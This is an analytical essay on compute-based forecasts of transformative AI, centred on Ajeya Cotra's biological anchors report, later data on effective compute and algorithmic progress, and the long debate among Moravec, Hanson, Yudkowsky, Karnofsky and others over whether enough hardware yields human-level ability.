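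The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP/s over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because existing systems needed much more experience than people. GPT-3 had read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had played StarCraft for about 10,000 lifetimes. This gave a median of 10^27 FLOP. She then ruled out anything below 10^23, the computation used for AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27, reasoning that a company would already have trained a transformative model if training one cost so little. This raised the median to 10^28.

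The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but assumes only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in human DNA. Evolution had to search only among genomes, which are tiny compared with the brains they build, and perhaps engineers could do the same. Cotra doubted this because, by the same reasoning, her video-game learner would have cost less than $3 million, yet nobody had managed to build one.

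For the evolution anchor, she estimated the computation in all the nervous systems of our ancestors since the first neurons. She assumed that a typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

She thought people could improve on evolution because its populations were far larger than necessary and its feedback about which animals were more capable was very noisy. The figure is therefore mostly a generous upper estimate, and she gave a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough.

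### Cotra's horizon and METR's

Cotra's effective horizon length, which measures how long a model goes without useful feedback during training, is easy to confuse with METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks the finished model can handle. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that METR's measure has grown exponentially since 2019, along with training compute.

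The two horizons can differ greatly for the same model. A language model in pretraining gets feedback after every token, so its horizon in Cotra's sense is about a second or less, but the best public models of May 2026 had a METR horizon of about 12 hours.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's report, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) conflates the two. He argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, which is based on seconds, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But that anchor is a claim about training, and models that learned mainly from short-horizon feedback now complete tasks that take people hours. This is some evidence for the anchor, but it isn't conclusive, because developers also train models by rewarding them for finishing whole tasks, which lengthens the horizon.

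### From computation to dates

To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra projected three trends. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two to two and a half years after that, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a total improvement of 100-fold for the anchors requiring the least computation and 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

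For each year, the model adds up the chance that each anchor's requirement is affordable, weighted by that anchor's probability:

chance of TAI by year *y* = sum over anchors of [weight × chance that FLOP required in *y* ≤ FLOP affordable in *y*]

The 10% assigned to "none of these" counts as a 10% chance of no transformative AI this century. The median in Cotra's report was 2052. She later rounded it to 2050, and Alexander gives 2053.

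She also published an aggressive and a conservative version. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects the results:

| Chance of TAI | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra recalls that the model's results were close to her overall view in 2020. By August 2022 her median had moved to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Cotra gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered her bar for what would count as transformative, become more hopeful about short-horizon training and seen faster progress than she expected.

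Readers who commented on the update questioned other inputs. One had heard that newer data suggested algorithms became twice as efficient every year, and asked whether she still assumed it took 2.5 years. Another pointed to DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, which found that training data should grow in proportion to parameters instead of more slowly. For a model of the size she had in mind, this would raise the computation required roughly tenfold and push the date later.

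Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), also written for Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in which AI attracts more investment and does more of the research that improves AI as it becomes able to do more tasks. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His best guess was that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of those tasks. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. According to Open Philanthropy, the model's median run takes three years to get from the 20% level to AGI.

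Covering four orders of magnitude in three years requires growth of more than 20-fold a year. Steady growth of 2.5-fold a year would take ten years, so most of the speed comes from the feedback loop and the investment it attracts. Alexander reports that Davidson's version moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

### The growth of effective compute

Alexander compares both forecasts with later data, using a report card on Davidson's model that John Crox published in 2025 with figures from Epoch AI. Epoch found that training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year. Better algorithms had made each operation three times as useful every year, so effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold.

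That last figure is probably a slip, since it is also Epoch's figure for computation without better algorithms. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which appears to be Crox's original post, says Davidson's model assumed about 2.5-fold growth and puts the measured rate at about 12-fold. Cotra's trends for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5:

1.32 (cheaper hardware) × 1.41 (more spending) × 1.32 (better algorithms) ≈ 2.5

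The difference matters because the forecasts cover such a long distance. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the middle of Cotra's range lies about twelve orders of magnitude higher than the computation used for AlphaStar. At a constant rate of growth:

years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀(growth per year)

| Growth in effective compute per year | Where the figure comes from | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
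|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Cotra's later trends and Davidson's original model | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | Alexander's figure for the old forecasts | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | Alexander's figure for the measured rate | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold | *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* | 11 | 2031 |

Only the first rate gives a date close to Cotra's median. But a constant rate is a simplification, because she expected very fast growth until 2025 and slower growth afterwards.

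For those first five years, her forecast of raw computation was very accurate. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. If the price halves every 2.5 years, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP by 2025, and a $1 billion training run would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with those of superforecasters in a 2022 tournament. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, far below Cotra's $1 billion by 2025. Developers had already spent more than $35 million on a run when the comparison came out in 2023, though $1 billion by 2025 still looked high then.

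### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra's large error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, Krizhevsky's 2012 network. The most efficient needed 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

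She then lowered this rate because she expected benchmarks to overstate progress towards a transformative model. Many researchers work directly on narrow benchmarks like image classification, while nobody could yet work directly on a transformative model. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her forecasting model.

| Source | Gain from algorithms per year | Time to halve the computation |
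|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Cotra, most anchors | 1.3- to 1.4-fold | 2 to 3 years |
| Epoch AI, as Alexander reports | 3-fold | About 8 months |

Measured in orders of magnitude, about 70% of the gap between Cotra's and Epoch's estimates comes from the image data and the rest from her adjustment. Alexander says later research found that rates of algorithmic progress differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Researchers had already made the simplest improvements on easy tasks such as matching a 2012 network, while there is much more room to improve the most advanced models.

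Cotra also set too low a limit on algorithmic progress. For the medium-horizon anchor, she assumed that better algorithms could reduce the computation needed for training at most 1,000-fold by 2100. At Epoch's rate, they would reach that limit in just over six years, around the end of 2026.

Researchers can't observe effective compute directly. They infer the gain from algorithms by comparing models, and the result depends on which abilities they compare. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro surpasses GPT-4 with about half the pretraining computation, which is hard to reconcile with algorithms improving by only 30% a year.

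### Sensitivity to a single number

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, whom Alexander quotes, was one of two critics who noticed early on how much the forecast depended on its trends. Nostalgebraist pointed to Moore's law, arguing that if computing keeps getting cheaper, people will eventually be able to afford any anchor, even a rerun of evolution, so the elaborate biology adds little. Nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that "she spent time on the wrong things".

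The point about Moore's law is stronger for 2100 than for 2050. Cotra's price trend makes computing about 4,000 times cheaper in the thirty years to 2050, which accounts for 3.6 of the twelve orders of magnitude. The rest has to come from more spending and better algorithms. The criticism about algorithms, though made only in passing, turned out to be more important than the one about Moore's law.

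Marius Hobbhahn of the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) that Cotra's model gave too little weight to early dates. He thought algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also called the model overconfident because it used single values for the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms instead of ranges that change over time.

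A calculation with Cotra's numbers supports him. Raising only the algorithmic factor from 1.32 to 3 increases total growth to 5.6-fold a year, so twelve orders of magnitude take 16 years instead of 30. At her original growth rate, an error of three orders of magnitude in the computation required would move the date by less than eight years. Her best guess used a very wide probability distribution for the computation required but a single value for each trend. The aggressive version allowed for faster change, but her best guess put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at only 18%.

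*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that the distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, so it shouldn't reduce anyone's uncertainty about dates by much. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set limits on the date.

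The limits also depend on the growth rate. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year from GPT-3's level, it reaches the medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors in about 2031 and 2064. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it reaches them in about 2024 and 2037. The two ranges overlap by only six years, although they use the same biological anchors.

### Whether a date of 2030 confirms the model

With Epoch's growth rates, the model in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* predicts full automation of the economy around 2030, or 2026 in its aggressive scenario and 2035 in its conservative one. Alexander says this matches current expectations. He finds it encouraging for forecasters that correcting two inputs would have given such a good answer in 2020, though he concedes it may have been luck.

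Besides changing the growth rates, the same post adjusts the model to reflect that AI can already do a small fraction of research tasks. In a model built around a feedback loop, this adjustment can also bring the date forward.

The result roughly matches the forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, where Daniel Kokotajlo gives 2029 as his median for the full automation of coding and his co-author Eli gives the early 2030s. But the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, which matches the date from Cotra's uncorrected model. Neither match is exact because the definitions differ.

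Kokotajlo's forecast isn't independent evidence either. He recalls that soon after Cotra's spreadsheet came out, he replaced her values with ones he believed and got a median of about 2030. If people who use the model expect AI around 2030, their agreement with a corrected version of it is weak evidence that the model is right.

The data since 2020 test the model's inputs. They don't test its central assumption, that a certain amount of effective compute will produce transformative AI, because nobody has built such an AI and the economy is nowhere near growing at 30% a year. (Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected that assumption from the start.)

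Cotra's assumption about model size already looks doubtful. She expected a transformative model to use 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. She later estimated that a leading model uses 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At three tokens a second, that is about 10^12 FLOP per second, or 10,000 times less. If models of that size transform the economy by 2030, the corrected forecast will have been right about the date, but the neural-network anchors will have greatly overestimated the model size required.

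The evidence will improve as effective training compute reaches more of the anchors' medians, and the dates can be roughly estimated. GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, the same result would have taken about 8 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is well above the lifetime anchor's median and about a twelfth of the short-horizon anchor's. If the largest training runs and algorithmic efficiency both keep growing threefold a year, effective compute will reach the short-horizon median in late 2027 and the medium-horizon median in 2031.

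Whitfill and colleagues doubt that computation will keep growing at its recent pace through 2030. In their model, spending on computation also funds the experiments that improve algorithms, so slower growth in that spending would slow algorithmic progress too. If growth in computation fell to Cotra's 1.9-fold a year and algorithmic gains fell to 1.7-fold, effective compute would not reach the medium-horizon median until about 2036.

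Fast growth can't continue for long after 2031. If the largest run costs $1 billion today and hardware prices keep halving every 2.5 years, a run that reaches the long-horizon median in 2035 would cost about $1 trillion, more than three times Cotra's limit of 1% of the largest economy's output. If the medium-horizon anchor also proves too low, reaching the long-horizon anchor could therefore take much longer than it would at the growth rate of the last few years.

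## Does enough hardware bring human-level ability?

Moravec, Kurzweil, Cannell and Cotra used different figures for the brain, but their forecasts depend on the same four premises:

1. The brain's abilities come from computation, and scientists can estimate the amount.
2. A machine that does the same amount of computation could match those abilities.
3. Suitable software will appear soon after researchers can afford the hardware.
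4. Hardware will keep improving at roughly its past rate.

If all four are true, human-level AI should arrive soon after affordable brain-equivalent hardware. Cotra's reasoning was similar, but she used the computation needed for training instead of the speed of a working brain.

### Whether scientists can measure the brain's computation

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, an exchange that Hanson (1998) opened, Paul Hughes objected that Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power ignored microtubules, the tiny protein tubes inside every neuron. Hughes argued that if microtubules take part in computing, the estimate should rise at least 100-fold. Moravec replied that his estimate already covers whatever the insides of the cells contribute, because he started from what the whole retina achieves and a computer running at 1,000 MIPS gets similar results.

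This is a good answer for the retina. It works for the rest of the brain only if other tissue does a similar amount of useful computing for its volume, which nobody has shown. Forecasters can keep the premise despite that uncertainty if they use a range of estimates, but the range is wide.

### Why the brain's figure is neither a floor nor a ceiling

Yudkowsky argued in his 2021 dialogue with an imaginary Moravec that a machine might need fewer operations than the brain because it can do many more of them one after another. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second, such as recognising a face, can involve only about 100 steps in a row. The brain compensates by using billions of neurons at once. A chip can do billions of steps in a row every second. One fast processor can do the jobs of a thousand slow ones in turn, and it can also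 speed up calculations in which each step needs the previous result, which adding more slow processors can't do.

Looking up a word in an alphabetical list of 100,000 words shows how this can save work. A processor with time for many steps can check the middle of the list, discard the half that can't contain the word, and repeat, which takes at most 17 comparisons. A system with time for only one step has to compare the word with all 100,000 entries at once.

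Moravec had met a related problem in 1992, when he tried to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. The processors took so long to exchange data that none of the half a dozen approaches he tried got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS for the ordinary workstation on his desk.

Current AI doesn't fully exploit the speed of serial processing. Graphics processors do thousands of operations at once, and GPT-3 passes each token through only 96 layers in a row, though models that write out their reasoning can take many more steps. Even so, Cotra's figure for a leading model works out to about 10^12 FLOP/s at reading speed, roughly a thousandth of her figure for the brain, so these models didn't need to match the brain's FLOP/s to gain the abilities they already have.

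Yudkowsky expects the brain's "software" to be less than 1% as efficient as the best possible design. He points out that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its computation, and that evolution has had much less time to improve general intelligence than to improve neurons. Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he wouldn't bet on AGI software being well over 100 times as efficient as the brain if AGI arrives in the coming decades. He was talking about what engineers are likely to build, not the best possible design.

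Matching human abilities with current methods might also take far more computing power than the brain uses. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, some program of that speed can produce human abilities, but engineers may not know how to write or train it.

Cotra allowed for this by giving her model ten times the brain's speed, partly based on comparisons between natural and artificial designs. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of her report, Alexander notes that the gaps in Paul Christiano's comparisons span five orders of magnitude and change over time. Solar panels, for instance, were once several orders of magnitude worse than nature's equivalent and may eventually be better. In the 2025 discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a defender of Cotra's method also worries about this step, because it assumes that the gap is about the same in different fields and the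 evidence comes mainly from one eight-page document. The commenter suggests repeating the comparison for earlier dates, such as 1950 and 2000, to see whether the gap stays constant.

### Birds, aeroplanes and a ship as big as the moon

Daniel Kokotajlo used a comparison with flight to dispute the common view that human-level AI must be far off because the brain is complicated, efficient and poorly understood. A sceptic in 1900 could have pointed out that nobody knew how birds soared for so long without flapping, or how they steered so well. Yet the Wright brothers flew in 1903, about when engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram. Kokotajlo guessed that power per kilogram was the key variable before his research assistant collected the data, which fitted the guess.

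He explains that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even when a simple, wasteful one would be good enough for engineers. The brain would therefore look much the same whether human-level AI was easy or hard to build. A sceptic who points to a feature of the brain, such as how little data it needs, must also show that AI can't do without that feature and that engineers won't quickly find a way to reproduce it once their networks are large enough.

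This is a convincing reply to the argument from complexity, but it doesn't show that AI is close. Kokotajlo calls the flight example weak evidence because it is a single case. He also wrote that with engines 100 times as powerful, inventors could have flown a very crude craft, kept stable by a low centre of gravity. A low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise such a craft, and he later said this mistake made him take more seriously the possibility that AI researchers are missing important insights.

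Alexander's 2022 review gives an opposing example, in which a Victorian scientist wants to know when people will travel through space. He notices that the moon already does so, measures how fast ships are growing, and calculates that they will be as big as the moon in 2052. His trend is real, but making a ship bigger doesn't help it leave the Earth. Engine power per kilogram was useful for forecasting flight because a shortage of it kept aeroplanes on the ground.

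Yudkowsky makes the same objection with electricity. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks comparing operations is just as misguided, because brains and AI systems use them differently. Karnofsky replies that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously under certain conditions. For example, AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, and show insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power. He believes computation comes much closer to meeting such conditions than power does. The dispute then becomes whether more computation has in fact produced more ability.

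### McCarthy's missing ideas and Moravec's ladder

Moravec recalls that John McCarthy, who thought existing computers were fast enough, joked that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec's 1998 paper on brain hardware made the case for faster computers with a ladder of vision tasks:

| Computer speed | What a vision program could do in real time |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot |
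| 10 MIPS | Follow a complex grey pattern, as guided missiles did |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |

Robots became more capable as computers got faster. By the mid-1990s, when robot vehicles began to drive long distances, researchers had expensive workstations that ran 100 million instructions per second (MIPS). In 2004, Moravec's company, Seegrid, was building vehicles that steered by vision using onboard computers with about 1,000 MIPS.

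Robin Hanson, an economist, objected that Moravec had chosen favourable examples, such as chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, where progress had followed computer speed. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need so much computing, and had worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Faster computers might not help with those problems. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing and knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would supply the knowledge too. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got vastly more computing, but he still thought computer power determined the pace of progress.

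Wlodzislaw Duch, another commentator, argued that speed was necessary but that a machine also needed the right structure. He cited Japan's Fifth Generation programme, which advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second but achieved little. Moravec answered that nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, even though its brain is only about 1,000 times smaller than ours. He estimated that AI's computers had been 100 million times less powerful than the human brain.

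Language models have since answered much of Hanson's question in Moravec's favour. They acquire knowledge by training on trillions of words, so supplying knowledge has itself become largely a matter of computation. But this required new methods as well as a huge store of digital text. McCarthy was right that ideas were missing, but his claim that existing computers were fast enough looks much weaker. On a 1-MIPS computer, a model with 10 billion parameters would take more than five hours to produce one word, even if the machine had enough memory:

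2 × 10^10 operations ÷ 10^6 operations per second = 20,000 seconds

A radically better design might still need very little hardware. Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. No one can rule this out, but no known method comes close to achieving it.

### Whose hardware counts

Hanson also asked whose computer determines how fast AI progresses. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, a sponsor could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the fastest machine any AI researcher can use, Moravec needed data on those machines rather than on typical workstations.

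Moravec responded with a simple model in which a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each use a 100-MIPS workstation that costs the same. He assumed that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS and that the price of computing halves every year.

| Researchers | Computing for each one | Hardware fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One workstation's worth | Year 20 |
| 500 | 2 times as much | Year 19 |
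| 125 | 8 times as much | Year 17 |
| 10 | 100 times as much | Year 14 |

Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in 14 years, because many discoveries depend on luck and more people get more chances. Hanson pointed out that the model also needed to specify how many trials were required and how that number depended on staff and computers. If adding people always sped up research proportionally, the best plan would be to stop work until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people.

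The exchange shows a gap in the premise that software soon follows hardware. How soon it follows depends on how many experiments researchers still have to do, which can't be inferred from the date when hardware becomes affordable. The premise also holds only if AI researchers can use the hardware. The supercomputers that first reached Moravec's estimates were mostly used for other work, while today's AI companies have huge computers and thousands of staff.

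### Scaling laws and the software that uses them

The best later evidence that computation produces ability comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that, when nothing else limits a language model, its prediction error (called the loss) falls with training compute *C* roughly as:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

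Ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could predict the benefit of a larger training run before paying for it. By contrast, Moravec had only a list of tasks, one for each computer speed.

The formula predicts a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, but nobody knows what loss corresponds to human-level ability. The formula also describes only one family of methods. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Yudkowsky's dialogue, asked whether more computing could make an old chess-style search program match AlphaGo, or make a chatbot like ELIZA match GPT-3.

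Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that each method benefits from extra computation only up to a point. A new method is often only modestly better at first, but it keeps improving where the old one levels off. Carl Shulman argued that researchers tend to find such methods once they have enough computing power to experiment. He noted that the computation used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so hardware probably explained more of the progress.

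Alexander's review reports that Paul Christiano tested this idea in chess by comparing Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern program. He found that modern software could have won that championship with about 1/50 of the computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. By this measure, hardware mattered more. But no practical amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to the 2015 standard, so reaching that level required new software.

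The chess result supports a weaker version of the premise. Faster hardware makes new methods worth trying and lets researchers test them, but somebody still has to invent them, and how long that takes can vary. Training data can also run short. One reader of Karnofsky's reply worried that nobody knows what data or practice environments would teach a machine general intelligence. Another answered that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend a further $1 billion to hire 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to build the data and environments. That would help if the company knew which data and environments it needed.

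### If the hardware trend changes

Past growth doesn't guarantee that computing will keep getting cheaper. Alexander tested a slower trend in Cotra's model by making the price of computing halve every 3.5 years instead of 2.5. He also limited spending to 0.1% of the economy instead of 1%, assumed slower economic growth, let algorithms improve faster, and changed the weights of the anchors. Together these changes moved the median forecast only from 2052 to about 2065.

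The trend could also speed up. In about 2004 Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why computing should keep improving at the same rate for decades after computers matched people, since machines that thought thousands of times faster could also do the research. Kurzweil replied that their faster research was what would keep the trend going, but he didn't explain why it would preserve exactly the old rate. Research by machines would affect the date of human-level AI only if less capable systems already speed up research, as Davidson assumes in his model.

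### Yudkowsky's unknown function

Yudkowsky's central criticism in 2021 was that a hardware forecast uses only one of the three things that determine the date:

- how much computing power is available, which people can plot and extend
- how much researchers know about building AI, which is much harder to measure
- how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge, about which he thought we know almost nothing

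Human-level AI becomes possible in the first year when:

computing power available ≥ computing power required with that year's knowledge

The left side rises and the right side falls, so he was confident that they would eventually meet, but he didn't think anyone could say when. He illustrated this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, it wouldn't give a date, because nobody knows today's minimum.

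A hypothetical example shows how much a falling computing requirement can shorten the wait for human-level AI. Suppose that such AI now requires a million times more computing power than anyone has, and that available computing power doubles every two years. If the requirement stays fixed, the wait is about 40 years. If it halves every year, the wait is about 13 years, and if it falls tenfold every year, the wait is about five.

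Cotra did account for falling computing requirements by estimating algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky answered that researchers would find an approach that used computation differently, rather than just train the huge network she described more efficiently. If algorithms had improved only as fast as she assumed, he argued, someone using 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its computing power. But in 2006 researchers could barely train networks with more than a few layers.

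He also cited Platt's law, a half-serious observation that forecasters always put AI thirty years away. Cotra's median forecast of about 2050 fits it almost exactly.

### Cotra's and Karnofsky's replies

Cotra had anticipated part of this criticism in her 2020 report. She argued that by the time one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one, so her dates might be too late. But her model also left out obstacles such as testing and a lack of data, so she treated the result as a rough central estimate. She expected it to be too optimistic about dates as early as 2025 and too pessimistic about dates as late as 2075.

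Karnofsky developed this into his main defence, that the method gives a "soft upper bound" on the date. Other methods might arrive sooner, but if they don't, the expensive route will still be available. The bound holds only if that route works, and Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. He expected a GPT-style network enlarged to Cotra's size and trained with 2021 methods to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to such a network would probably work, given decades of further innovation.

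Karnofsky also doubted that a new approach would replace deep learning by 2040, because deep learning had already produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade. He responded to Platt's law by saying that forecasts of "a few decades" made a few decades ago may turn out to be roughly right, so it is not embarrassing to be grouped with the people who made them. This fairly answers the charge that Cotra's date must be wrong. But it gives no positive reason to trust her method, since people who choose thirty years because it sounds reasonable will also sometimes be right.

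In Yudkowsky's dialogue, his imaginary opponents point out that he can't call their estimate both uninformative and clearly too high. He concedes this, and replies that biological estimates reveal little about when AI will arrive and that, for other reasons, he expects it sooner than they do.

### Alexander's verdict in 2026

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander thinks Cotra was right that progress would be fairly smooth and would come mainly from more computation and measurable gains in efficiency. The scaling laws have mostly held, and the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared. But Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's median forecast was too late. Yudkowsky had argued that either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better before 2050, and Alexander believes the first is happening. Cotra's main error was underestimating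 how fast algorithms would improve.

Test-time compute, the practice of letting a model do more computation before it answers, is the hardest case to classify. Alexander dates its arrival to 2024 and sees it as a change in the trend, too small to count as a new paradigm. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders see it as the kind of change he predicted, because developers now get better results without training a much larger model. The disagreement is partly about the word "paradigm". These models are still neural networks trained on large amounts of data, as Cotra expected, but her model has no term for the amount of computation they do before answering.

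Yudkowsky's forecast that GPT-style networks would soon level off now looks wrong, although it hasn't been tested exactly, because nobody has trained a network of the size Cotra described and current models have had much more than GPT-3's training. He also doubted that mixture-of-experts models would lead anywhere, but they are now common. He added that even a modest innovation of that kind would undermine Cotra's calculations if it more than halved costs every two years. Algorithms have improved considerably faster than that, so he was right on this point.

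The argument about method is unresolved. In December 2025 Yudkowsky still considered his critique clearly right in hindsight. The defender of Cotra's approach in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* called it flawed but better than any other way of predicting timelines that people had tried.

### A requirement that keeps falling

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. By its figures, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, whereas the average rate would have produced a drop of less than 50-fold over the same period.

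Cheaper hardware explains little of this. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, it falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which leaves:

13 ÷ 1.3 = 10

The remaining tenfold annual drop comes from smaller and better models, more efficient ways of running them and perhaps lower profit margins. Much of it, though not all, is probably a reduction in computation. A forecaster who estimates how much computing a task takes and then accounts only for falling hardware prices could therefore be far too pessimistic within a few years.

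The finding concerns the cost of running models on tasks that some model can already do. Once someone has built a large model, developers can often train a smaller, cheaper one to imitate it, so the first model to reach a new level of ability may need much more computation than its successors. For abilities that no machine has yet, forecasters have no current cost to work from and no good evidence that the required computation is falling at the same rate.
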